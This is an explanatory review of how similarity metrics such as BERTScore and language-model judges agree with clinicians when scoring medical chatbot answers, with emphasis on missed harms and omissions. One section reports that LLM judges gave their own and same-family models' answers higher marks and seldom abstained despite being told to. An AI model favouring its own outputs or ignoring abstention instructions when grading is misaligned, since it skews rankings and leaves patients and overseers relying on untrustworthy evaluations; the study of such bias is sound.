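On both tasks, a developer relying on BERTScore would have kept the original model and rejected the version the judge found most accurate. In the conversations, the original model had the highest BERTScore and the lowest accuracy. The trained versions wrote short replies that often mixed Arabic with English medical terms. The judge had instructions to ignore this mixing, whereas BERTScore compared the replies with clinicians' answers in Arabic.

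The comparison depends on the judge, which the students checked only on short answers. But they also describe a failure that can be recognised without a judge, in which another trained version produced degenerate, repetitive text and had unusually high BERTScores.

### Three metrics on the same answers

Few medical studies report BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore together. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for 12 language models on CareQA-Open, a set of 2,769 questions that a language model rewrote from multiple-choice exams for healthcare specialists in Spain. The reference answer for each question is the correct option from the exam, often a few words, such as "Four weeks."

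The next table shows six of the models. The judge is Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text, and the last column gives each model's accuracy on the original multiple-choice exams.

| Model | BERTScore | BLEURT | MoverScore | LLM judge | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.841 | −1.212 | 0.501 | 0.088 | 60.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.831 | −1.180 | 0.491 | 0.588 | 65.0% |
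| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.768 | −1.140 | 0.515 | 0.130 | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.761 | −1.496 | 0.485 | 0.227 | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.660 | −1.283 | 0.508 | 0.313 | 83.7% |
| Med42-8B | 0.293 | −1.441 | 0.503 | 0.105 | 68.3% |

BERTScore ranks Mistral-7B first, BLEURT and MoverScore rank Mixtral first, and the judge ranks Yi-1.5-9B first. Of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 models, BERTScore and BLEURT order 45 the same way, BLEURT and MoverScore 35, and BERTScore and MoverScore only 22, fewer than the 33 expected by chance.

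Nobody rated these answers by hand, so it isn't clear which ranking is most accurate. The multiple-choice results are only a rough check, because knowing the right option and writing a good answer are different skills, but they support neither BERTScore's ranking nor the judge's. Mistral-7B, which BERTScore ranks first, has the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the 12 models, and Yi-1.5-9B, which the judge ranks first, has the third lowest. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest accuracy and the second-lowest BERTScore.

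Blank answers may explain part of the disagreement. Med42-8B averages between 0.83 and 0.88 on BERTScore in four other sets of medical questions, so wording alone is very unlikely to explain its 0.293 here. BERTScore's software gives an empty answer 0, so a model that left most questions blank would average about this low. The BLEURT averages for Mistral-7B and Mixtral also have more than twice the standard error of any other model's, which suggests that those two averages cover far fewer answers. Anyone who compares systems by their averages should report how many answers were blank and how the software scored them.

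MoverScore ranges only from 0.485 to 0.515 across the 12 models. With thousands of answers, the standard error is mostly 0.001, so even a gap of 0.005 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to know whether such a gap matters for patients. The BLEURT averages are all negative, which suggests an older checkpoint, since BLEURT-20 scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

The three metrics agree better on some other data. On MedText, a set of questions about diagnosis and treatment, all three rank Mistral-7B first. But the judge ranks it last there too, so agreement among similarity metrics does not prove that their ranking is right. Arias-Duart and colleagues also found that a model's results on one set of open-ended questions did not reliably predict its results on another, so a ranking from exam questions may not hold for patients' messages.

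### What averaging can and cannot correct

These results fit a simple model of a metric's errors. Let *q* be a system's true quality on the metric's scale, *b* a bias shared by all of its answers, and ε₁ to ε_M the random errors on *M* questions. Then

Average score = *q* + *b* + (ε₁ + … + ε_M) / *M*

If each random error has a standard deviation of σ, the last term has a standard deviation of σ / √*M*, so it shrinks as the test grows. Random variation in a model's wording is one source of such error. Arias-Duart and colleagues had models answer each question 11 times, and BLEURT's scores were among the least consistent. Averaged over thousands of questions, this variation nearly disappears.

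The bias *b* does not depend on *M*, so averaging over more questions does not remove the effect of a habit such as writing at length or mixing two languages.

Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.01, but its style lowers its score on the metric by 0.02. With σ = 0.10 and independent errors, A scores higher than B in only 24% of tests with 100 questions, and almost never in tests with 10,000. A larger test only makes the wrong result look more certain. If A were better by 0.05, it would score higher in 98% of 100-question tests despite the same bias.

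Systems of similar quality are therefore hard to rank, because a small bias can reverse their order. A hospital choosing between two good products is likely to face this problem. Testing on harder questions may help, since the systems in the hospitalization study differed more on difficult cases than on easy ones, but it does not remove the bias.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that an average of human ratings is unbiased but varies a lot when there are few of them, while an average of metric scores is biased but varies little. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) found that metrics in machine translation predicted the better of two systems more accurately than human raters did when there were few human judgments or when the systems were close in quality.

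The second finding is compatible with the example of systems A and B because people also find it hard to rank close systems. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 on a five-point scale and the difference between two systems' ratings on one question has a standard deviation of 1. With 25 questions, the raters would favour the better system only 69% of the time. A metric can do better than that if its bias is smaller than the gap. Such a small bias may be less likely for chatbots, whose answers vary more in length and content than translations do.

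Researchers can also combine the two sources. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) uses a technique called control variates to get an unbiased average from a metric and a limited number of human ratings. In its simplest form,

Corrected average = human average on the rated answers + (metric average on all answers − metric average on the rated answers)

For example, suppose clinicians rate a random 100 of a system's 1,000 answers and give them an average of 3.6 out of 5. A metric converted to the same scale averages 3.9 on those 100 answers and 3.8 on all 1,000. The clinicians' sample was therefore slightly better than the rest, and the corrected average is 3.6 + (3.8 − 3.9) = 3.5. Any constant bias in the metric appears in both averages, so it cancels out.

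The amount of rating work this saves depends on how well the metric agrees with clinicians on individual answers. If its scores correlate at *r* with their ratings and the correction is weighted optimally, the number of ratings needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about *r*². At a correlation of 0.4, which BERTScore reaches in its better results, the reduction is 16%, so clinicians would still have to rate 84 answers to get the precision that 100 ratings would give without the metric.

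## Whether a similarity score reveals unsafe answers

A similarity score is a poor guide to whether an answer is safe. Leaving out an emergency warning lowers BERTScore about as much as leaving out any other sentence of the same length. In one hospital study, physicians judged machine-written notes less safe than their colleagues' notes, yet the machine-written notes had higher BERTScores. Only one published study appears to have compared BERTScore with clinicians' ratings of harm in medical answers, and it found a very weak relationship. No such study seems to exist for BLEURT or MoverScore.

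### Accuracy and harm

A single wrong instruction or missing warning can harm a patient, so a system's average accuracy doesn't determine how often it gives harmful advice. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had language models answer simulated patients' questions about preparing for a colonoscopy. Medical raters checked the answers against a hospital's instructions. They called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly lead to poor bowel preparation, a broken medication or fasting rule, or a cancelled procedure.

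| Model | Correct answers | Harmful errors / all errors | Answers with a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 68.1% | 37 / 114 | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1% | 30 / 58 | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 11 / 28 | 3.6% |
| o3 | 93.5% | 11 / 17 | 4.3% |

GPT-4.1 and o3, the two most accurate models, gave far fewer harmful answers than Llama and Mistral, so accuracy does matter for safety. But Llama was ten points more accurate than Mistral and gave harmful answers almost as often. The most accurate model, o3, gave no fewer harmful answers than GPT-4.1 and had the largest share of errors that were harmful. Even a metric that measured accuracy perfectly would not show how often a model's errors are harmful.

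Many of the harmful errors were omissions. For example, some answers left out the need for a driver after the procedure or the rules for people who take diabetes tablets.

### Wrong instructions and missing warnings

An answer can harm a patient by recommending something dangerous (commission) or by leaving out something the patient needs (omission). In BERTScore, a dangerous addition lowers precision and a missing warning lowers recall.

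Suppose a 60-token reference answer includes a ten-token warning to go to hospital if breathing becomes difficult, and ten tokens of good wishes. One candidate copies everything except the warning, and another copies everything except the good wishes. With invented cosines of 0.97 for the copied tokens and 0.83 for the missing ones, both candidates have

Recall = (50 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.83) / 60 = 0.947

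Precision is 0.97 and F1 is 0.958 for both. The same happens with additions. A candidate that copies the whole reference and adds ten tokens would have a precision of 0.95 whether those tokens tell the patient to double the dose or mention drinking warm tea. With a real encoder the scores would differ slightly, but because of the wording, not the danger. A wrong instruction that replaces a correct one, such as a changed dose, may lower the score even less.

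Weighting words by idf can make unsafe omissions harder to detect. If most references in a test set include advice on when to seek emergency care, words such as "emergency" get little weight, and leaving out this advice lowers a candidate's score only slightly.

Recall also can't show whether a candidate includes a warning that the reference lacks. If a candidate adds a warning that the clinician forgot, its precision falls, just as it would if the addition were dangerous. MoverScore and BLEURT each give a single number, which doesn't distinguish additions from omissions.

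In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted precision and recall to measure harm by applying them to medical actions instead of tokens. For each of 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. An action rated 9 could cause severe harm if omitted, and an action rated 1 could cause severe harm if recommended. Precision falls when a system recommends inappropriate actions, and recall falls when it omits appropriate ones. Severe errors count more than mild ones.

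Across 24 AI systems, advice that could cause severe harm occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues caution that their strict automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. *IatroBench* (2026), another test of clinical omissions, also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it covered, although the evidence was weaker for GPT-5.2.

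BERTScore's recall can detect omissions under favourable conditions. On one set of clinical notes, Ben Abacha and colleagues found that recall had a correlation of −0.85 with experts' scores for omitted content. BERTScore's precision had a correlation of only −0.56 with scores for invented content, compared with −0.73 for ROUGE-1's precision. BLEURT's correlations were −0.76 for omissions and −0.49 for inventions.

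These correlations may not carry over to answers to patients, which vary more than notes do. They also concern missing or invented content, not how those errors would affect a patient. And BERTScore can miss false content altogether. *MedMeta* tested six models with negated evidence, and four of them wrote conclusions with slightly higher average BERTScores than they had with the true evidence.

### Notes for patients leaving the emergency department

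The clearest contrast between BERTScore and clinicians' ratings of safety comes from a study of clinical notes rather than answers to questions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the notes that emergency physicians write when they hand a patient over to a hospital ward. They trained Llama 2 on records from 1,500 visits to a New York hospital and kept 100 more visits for testing.

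Three emergency physicians then rated a machine-written and a physician-written note for each of 50 patients. On their five-point safety scale, 1 meant a life-threatening risk and 5 meant no identified risk. The physicians had to assume that nobody would correct the machine-written note before it was used.

| Measure | Machine-written notes | Physician-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
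| BERTScore recall | 0.876 | 0.827 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness (1–5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Safety (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The machine's notes scored higher on both BERTScore measures, but the physicians rated their colleagues' notes higher on every quality. The machine's notes had higher recall, which should reflect completeness, yet the physicians found them less complete.

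None of the notes got the worst safety rating. Raters gave the second-worst in 11 of their 150 overall safety ratings of the machine's notes and in one of 150 for the physicians'. Missing information and faulty logic were the main dangers. Invented facts were rare, and the raters considered them at most a mild risk.

The machine's notes had an advantage because the research team had edited the reference handoff notes to improve their quality, and the model had trained on notes edited in the same way. The physicians' notes shared few two-word sequences with the references (a ROUGE-2 of 0.088, against 0.322 for the machine's), which suggests that the editing changed a great deal. Hartman and colleagues add that physicians write concisely, use jargon and draw on knowledge that isn't in the records, all of which can lower a similarity score.

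Matching the style of the references may therefore have raised the machine's BERTScore. That would explain the result but wouldn't make the score any more useful for judging safety. The three raters had helped edit the references, so a dislike of that style is unlikely to explain their ratings.

The study compares averages for two sources of notes. It doesn't show whether the machine's lowest-scoring notes were also its most dangerous. A hospital would need to know this before using BERTScore to pick out notes for review.

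### BERTScore and ratings of harm

*Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2024) is the only study that correlates BERTScore with harm in single medical answers. A doctor and two medical students rated answers from seven open-weight models to patients' questions from LiveQA. They judged the extent of possible harm (none; mild or moderate; severe harm or death) and its likelihood (low, medium or high). The table gives Pearson correlations with four of their ratings. Higher ratings appear to mean worse answers, so a useful metric would have strongly negative correlations.

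| Rating | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of possible harm | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Likelihood of possible harm | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Missing content | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The correlations have the expected sign, but a correlation of −0.17 means that BERTScore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. A lack of harmful answers can't explain the weak correlation, because the raters thought that 10% to 38% of the answers, depending on the model, could cause severe harm or death.

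If anything, the study design probably biased the results in BERTScore's favour. For each model, Diekmann and colleagues chose the 35 answers with the highest BERTScores, the 35 with the lowest and 35 from the middle. Including so many extreme scores tends to strengthen a correlation. The raters also saw the reference answers, which may have led them to rate answers more highly when they resembled the references.

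PMC-Llama's training data included LiveQA, and the model sometimes repeated a reference answer word for word. It had the second-highest average BERTScore of the seven models, but 59% of its answers lacked something of great clinical significance, the highest share of any model. One answer copied the reference exactly and got a perfect score, but the rater still found content missing because the reference itself had omitted it.

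The same study also includes a doctor's ratings of 1,080 answers to questions from MedQuAD, a collection based on US government health websites. For these answers, the correlation between BERTScore and the extent of harm was 0.00. This result is almost uninformative, because at most 1.5% of any model's answers were rated as potentially causing severe harm. The skew also complicates tests of other methods on these answers. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM judges matched clinicians' ratings of the extent of harm for 70% of the same answers on average.

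Ratings of harm are themselves uncertain. Diekmann and colleagues adapted their scales from *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, which asked raters to imagine someone acting on an answer and to estimate the consequences. That paper calls the results subjective estimates and notes that physicians often disagree about severity even when they know the circumstances. Such disagreement limits how closely any metric can correlate with the ratings, but the ratings in Diekmann's study did contain some signal, since the extent of harm correlated at 0.51 with missing content.

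Other studies have collected both similarity scores and estimates of harm without comparing them. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) estimated the harm that errors in clinical summaries could cause, and found less potential for harm in the best model's summaries than in those by medical experts. It also computed BERTScore and reported correlations of about 0.2 with physicians' preferences, but it did not report correlations with harm.

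### What a review of low-scoring answers would catch

Suppose a hospital uses BERTScore as a filter, with clinicians reading only the answers that score lowest. A chatbot writes 1,000 answers, 40 of them harmful, and clinicians review the 100 with the lowest scores. If harmful answers are twice as likely as the average answer to fall in that group, the clinicians will catch 20% of them, or eight, and miss the other 32. The remaining 92 answers they review will be harmless.

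A random sample of 100 answers would catch about four harmful ones, so choosing answers by the metric doubles the number found. But 3.6% of the 900 unread answers are still harmful, only slightly below the 4% rate before the review.

Doubling is also a slightly generous assumption. If scores and harm both followed a bell curve with a correlation of −0.17, the lowest-scoring 100 answers would contain about seven of the 40 harmful ones.

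If the scores of harmful and harmless answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the harmful curve is shifted just enough to produce the doubling, clinicians would have to read about 800 of the 1,000 answers to catch 36 of the 40 harmful answers.

Real chatbots may give unsafe answers more than 4% of the time. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that the chatbots tested gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on the chatbot. If 13% of answers were unsafe, the same filter would catch 26 of them and miss 104.

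### Whether researchers treat the scores as safety checks

Supporters can reply that a weak correlation with harm is not a fault in BERTScore, because nobody offered these metrics as safety checks. Soni and Demner-Fushman, for example, recommend them for comparing systems, and the three qualities their students rated did not include harm.

The reply is fair to the developers, but it helps patients only if the people who use the metrics measure safety in some other way, as some do. Hartman and colleagues had physicians rate safety directly and concluded that clinical evaluation was needed alongside the automatic scores. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for questions about medicines, argues that automated metrics miss too much. In that study, physicians, pharmacists and nurses graded safety. According to *Evaluating search-enabled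 large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, the CHART guideline for studies of chatbot health advice recommends reporting potentially harmful responses.

Other studies do not assess safety. The LLM judge that Li and colleagues used alongside BERTScore rated relevance, accuracy, completeness and fluency, but not harm. The physicians in Liu and colleagues' study did not rate harm either. Neither paper presents BERTScore as a test of safety, but a reader who sees good results on every measure could easily assume that the answers are safe.

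Diekmann and colleagues treated consistency as a form of safety. They asked each model the same question in several wordings and used BERTScore and other metrics to measure how similar its answers were. Inconsistent advice can be a warning sign, but a model that gives the same dangerous advice every time would score very well. They concluded from their own clinical ratings that existing metrics were insufficient.

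A study that reports BERTScore could also check for harm directly by having clinicians review a random sample of answers. The sample has to be large, because harmful answers can be rare. If clinicians read 100 answers and find no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

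## Whether retrained metrics or language-model judges agree better with clinicians

Training a metric on medical text sometimes brings its scores closer to clinicians' ratings and sometimes moves them further away. The clearest gain came from training a metric on reports of the same kind, and from the same hospital, as those it then scored. Language-model judges usually agree with clinicians better than similarity metrics do, but the difference can be tiny. In one test on answers to patients' questions, BERTScore did slightly better than a jury of three language models.

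### Medical encoders and generated diagnoses

In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced BERTScore's general encoder with each of three medical encoders in turn. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 parts of 186 hospital progress notes and asked it for the most likely diagnoses. The reference was the list of diagnoses in the doctor's plan. Physicians and other medical professionals rated the output for plausibility, level of detail and omissions.

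Of the three encoders, ClinicalBERT was trained on hospital notes, PubMedBERT on research abstracts, and SapBERT on UMLS, a large medical vocabulary that lists the various names of each concept. SapBERT's training gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" similar embeddings, which should help when the texts are mostly disease names.

The table also includes COMET, a metric that learns from ratings of translations, as BLEURT does.

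| Metric | Training material | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with SapBERT | Names of medical concepts | 0.185 |
| ROUGE-L | None | 0.113 |
| BERTScore with ClinicalBERT | Hospital notes | 0.067 |
| BERTScore with PubMedBERT | Research abstracts | 0.017 |
| COMET | Ratings of translations | −0.033 |
| COMET, trained further | Data from the same diagnosis task | −0.077 |
| ClinicalBLEURT | Expert scores for clinical notes | −0.176 |

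SapBERT did best, but its lead over ROUGE-L was not statistically significant. With 186 notes, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.185 is about 0.04 to 0.32. The study also left out BERTScore with its usual general encoder, so it can't show whether any medical encoder improves on it. The encoders trained on notes and abstracts had correlations close to zero, which suggests that training on medical text is not enough.

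ClinicalBLEURT's correlation was negative, so the diagnoses it scored higher tended to get slightly lower ratings. It was trained on family medicine and orthopaedics notes, which look very different from a list of hospital diagnoses. COMET's result also depends on the task. Croxford and colleagues cite a τ of 0.37 for it on MedAlign, a set of instructions about patients' records.

### Retraining on reports from the same hospital

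*Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* describes a more successful repair, of a metric called BARTScore. BARTScore uses a language model to calculate how probable the candidate is, given the reference:

BARTScore = (1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*c*ₜ | *c*₁ … *c*ₜ₋₁, reference)

Here *c*ₜ is the candidate's *t*-th token, and *n* is the number of tokens. If a candidate has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the score is (log 0.5 + log 0.1) / 2 = −1.50. Scores closer to zero are better.

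The researchers trained BARTScore further on PET scan reports from their own hospital. The training required no human ratings, because the model only had to learn how physicians word their conclusions. The metric's Spearman correlation with a physician's quality scores rose from 0.474 to 0.568, a statistically significant gain, compared with 0.398 for ROUGE-L. The two physicians' scores correlated at 0.654 on the 20 cases that both rated, so the retrained metric agreed with a physician nearly as well as a second physician did.

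Some of the gain may reflect style. All four models that wrote the summaries had trained on the same hospital's reports, and one of them, BART, is also the model inside the metric. BARTScore may therefore have learned to give higher scores to text from models like BART, which the physicians may have preferred for other reasons.

Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to other hospitals. The retrained metric's average score was 15% worse on summaries of reports from a clinical trial involving other physicians. Without physicians' ratings of those summaries, we cannot tell whether the summaries were worse or only differed in style.

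### When medical training lowers agreement

In a third study, training metrics on medical data slightly reduced their agreement with clinicians. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, studied machine-written summaries of HIV patients' hospital stays. Their metrics compare a summary with the patient's notes instead of a reference summary. Six clinicians checked the medical details in 245 sentences and found mistakes in 18% of the details.

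The table shows how strongly each metric correlates with the clinicians' error rate per sentence. CTC uses a model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a text.

| Metric | General training | Trained further on clinical text | Same, starting from a medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.516 |
| CTC | 0.507 | 0.462 | 0.439 |
| Entailment model | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
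| Average | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.468 |

The medical versions of BARTScore used a smaller base model, which may explain part of their decline. CTC used large models throughout, so model size can't explain its larger decline.

Adams and colleagues trace the decline to copying. On average, 95% of the words in a machine-written summary also appeared in the notes, compared with 88% for doctors' summaries. Copied text is usually correct, so a metric can look accurate just by rewarding copying. The share of copied words alone, computed without a language model, had a correlation of 0.457. General metrics rewarded copying more than medically trained ones did.

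A copied sentence can still be wrong. One summary repeated "rest" from an earlier note as the current plan, although the patient had become gravely ill.

On the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the order reversed, and the two medical versions of BARTScore had higher correlations (0.42 and 0.43) than the version with general training (0.30). These figures come from only about 61 sentences, but they are probably the better guide to chatbots, which mostly write in their own words.

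Adams and colleagues then trained a new metric on machine-written summaries. These had no ratings, so the target was the average score from several medically trained metrics. The new metric reached 0.564, compared with 0.539 for the best existing one. When they added the share of copied words to both, the figures were 0.573 and 0.547, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Across the three studies, the training that helped used text very similar to what the metric would later score. Training on other kinds of medical text, or on ratings of it, helped little and may have made the metrics worse. A hospital that wants to improve a metric for scoring its chatbot would therefore do better to train the metric on the chatbot's own answers than on research papers or clinical notes.

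### Newer attempts train a judge

All three studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the systems they tested write quite differently from current chatbots. No later study appears to have retrained BERTScore, MoverScore or BLEURT and checked the result against clinicians' ratings of answers to patients. More recent work trains LLM judges instead.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether French medical answers meant the same as the reference answers. Training Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, on 184 examples significantly improved its agreement with experts, to about the level of larger medical models. At four minutes per answer, an expert could rate 184 answers in about 12 hours.

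MedGemma-27B, a medical model, and Qwen-80B, a general one, agreed best with the experts, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital may therefore not need a commercial model or a medical one. But agreement also varied substantially with the model that had written the answers, so a judge that works well on one chatbot's answers may do worse on another's. Training reduced this variation for Phi-3.5-mini.

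### A jury of three models

MedHELM is a collection of 35 benchmarks for medical tasks. For its free-text tasks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) use a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rates an output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score is the mean of the nine ratings.

To test the jury, 20 clinicians rated 25 answers to patients' questions and 31 notes from doctors' visits on the same scales. The table gives intraclass correlations with the clinicians' average ratings. The last column gives the average agreement between pairs of clinicians.

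| Outputs | Jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to patients | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.520 |
| Notes of visits | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.458 |
| Both | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.426 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the language-model jury reflects clinicians' judgment better than the metrics do, but the evidence is weak. The jury's overall agreement with clinicians is only 0.03 higher than BERTScore's, and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore did better than the jury on answers to patients, and ROUGE-L did better than both on notes.

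These figures also look higher than ordinary correlations would. The study used a version of the ICC that describes the reliability of two sets of scores averaged together. If both sets are equally spread out, it is related to Pearson's *r* by

ICC = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

An ICC of 0.474 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and an ICC of 0.441 to about 0.28. Establishing a difference that small would take roughly 10,000 rated outputs.

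The jury's apparent lead over the clinicians may also come from how Bedi and colleagues measured agreement. They compared the jury with an average of clinicians' ratings, but each clinician with only one other. An average contains less random error, so it is easier to agree with. If two clinicians have an ICC of 0.426, one clinician compared with the average of two others would reach about 0.51, higher than the jury's 0.474.

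Stronger models have since replaced all three jurors, so a newer jury might do better. Judges already had a much larger lead over BERTScore in the rare-disease study.

### Ranking the same models with a judge and with BERTScore

The results in *BanTMedQA* can be used to compare how a language-model judge and BERTScore rank systems. Eight models received questions in standard Bangla, Bangla typed in Roman letters, and English, and answered them all in English. GPT-4.1 Mini, the judge, compared each answer with a physician's reference answer, and two physicians rated 600 of the answers.

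Eight models form 28 pairs. The table shows how many pairs each method puts in the same order as the physicians' average ratings.

| Language of the questions | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla in Roman letters | 28 | 26 |
| Standard Bangla | 20 | 24 |
| English | 22 | 23 |
| Total, out of 84 | 70 | 73 |

The judge orders only three more pairs correctly than BERTScore. One model, LLaVA-Med, was so poor that both methods always ranked it last, which accounts for 21 of each method's correct pairs. Without those pairs, BERTScore orders 49 of 63 correctly and the judge 52. The physicians' averages are also uncertain for models of similar quality.

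The judge's scores were too high. On the standard Bangla questions, it gave GPT-5-Mini an average of 80%, while the physicians gave it 58%. On individual answers, the judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the physicians'. The study doesn't report this correlation for BERTScore.

The judge overrated GPT-5-Mini more than any other model in all three languages. Both the judge and GPT-5-Mini are OpenAI models. On the English questions, the judge ranked GPT-5-Mini first and the physicians ranked it third.

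### Judges that favour their own answers

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* tests for such favouritism more directly. Five language models each answered 3,800 German exam questions by filling in a blank, usually with a single term. Physicians and nine LLM judges then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Ten physicians marked answers to the same 200 questions, which provided a reliable consensus to compare the judges with.

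Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, had a κ of 0.694 with the consensus, while the two smallest judges reached 0.444 and 0.327. The researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine and found an average κ of 0.709, so the best judge agreed with the consensus almost as well as a typical physician did. Pairs of physicians had an average κ of 0.612, which shows how much easier it is to agree with a consensus than with one physician. A term in a blank is much easier to mark than a full reply to a patient.

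To measure favouritism, the researchers compared the marks each judge gave its own answers with the marks that judges from other model families gave those answers. Four of the five models gave their own answers higher marks, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, judges also gave higher marks to other models in their own family, by 4 to 12 points.

General leniency may explain part of this, since a judge that marks all answers generously would show the same difference. That wouldn't change how the models rank, but scoring one model's answers too generously could. The physicians judged 66% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct and 57% of GPT-5 Nano's, so a judge that favoured GPT-5 Nano by 10 points could erase that gap.

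Using a judge from another model family reduces the risk of self-preference, but all three members of the MedHELM jury are also among the nine models that the project ranks. BERTScore doesn't generate answers, so it has no self-preference, but it gives higher scores to systems whose writing resembles the reference answers.

The judges also rarely abstained, although both they and the physicians were instructed to do so if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A hospital therefore can't count on a judge to refer difficult answers to a clinician. BERTScore can't abstain at all, and its score doesn't show whether the reference covers the point at issue.

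### Ratings of harm

Language-model judges have particular trouble judging safety. In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann and colleagues had five open-weight models rate the 1,080 MedQuAD answers from their earlier study, without reference answers. Three people with medical or public health training also rated each answer, and the table shows how often the models matched the median of these three ratings.

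| Rating | Least accurate judge | Most accurate judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Likelihood of harm | 57% | 93% | 79% |
| Extent of harm | 41% | 91% | 70% |
| Missing content | 13% | 89% | 68% |

The high figures are less reassuring than they look because so few of the answers were harmful that a judge could match most of the ratings by calling every answer harmless. Two of the judges, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, had identical accuracy on all eight qualities in the study, possibly because both gave nearly every answer the most common label.

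To test whether the judges could detect false answers, Diekmann and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 35 plausible answers that contradicted scientific consensus. The judges missed only one, which claimed that Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral infection, spreads through unpasteurised milk. The researchers ran no similar test for the extent of harm, so the study can't show whether the judges would recognise a dangerous omission.

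Human ratings of harm are uncertain too. All three raters gave the same rating in 66% of cases across the eight qualities, and the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study agreed poorly on whether an answer communicated risks.

### References, cost and new versions

Unlike similarity metrics, a language-model judge can work without a reference answer, so a hospital could use one on live messages that no clinician has answered. However, judges usually agree less with clinicians when they have no reference, as Yim and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

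A judge may also be less vulnerable to a faulty reference than a similarity metric, which always uses the whole reference. Bedi and colleagues found that some of their reference texts contained facts from a patient's record that the models had never received. When they removed the faulty cases, the jury's ranking of the models stayed the same. They attribute this to the jury's instructions, which let it use the reference only when needed.

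Language-model judges cost more than metrics. Bedi and colleagues estimate that testing nine models on MedHELM costs up to $11,739 at May 2025 prices, including about $7,300 for the jury of language models. For GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, the jury's ratings cost about 20 times as much as running the model on all 35 benchmarks.

A commercial judge can also change without notice. The German researchers requested Gemini 3 Flash by a name that refers to the provider's latest Flash model. If they run the same program next year, they may get a different model and a different κ. Requesting a fixed version helps until the provider withdraws it. A downloadable model avoids the problem, and Belmadani and colleagues' results suggest that such a model can be accurate enough.

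### Rubrics for each case

Rubrics are a current alternative to both similarity scores and general ratings. A clinician lists what a good output for one case has to contain and gives each item a weight. A language model then checks the output against the list. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of item *i* and *s*ᵢ, from 0 to 1, is how far the output satisfies it, the score is

Score = 100 × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

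For the question about isotretinoin and pregnancy, a rubric might give 5 points for a warning about birth defects, 3 for advice on contraception and 1 for mentioning dry skin. The answer "This drug may seriously harm an unborn baby" would score 5/9, or 56%, and "Isotretinoin can cause severe dry skin" would score 1/9, or 11%. BLEU ranked the second answer above the first.

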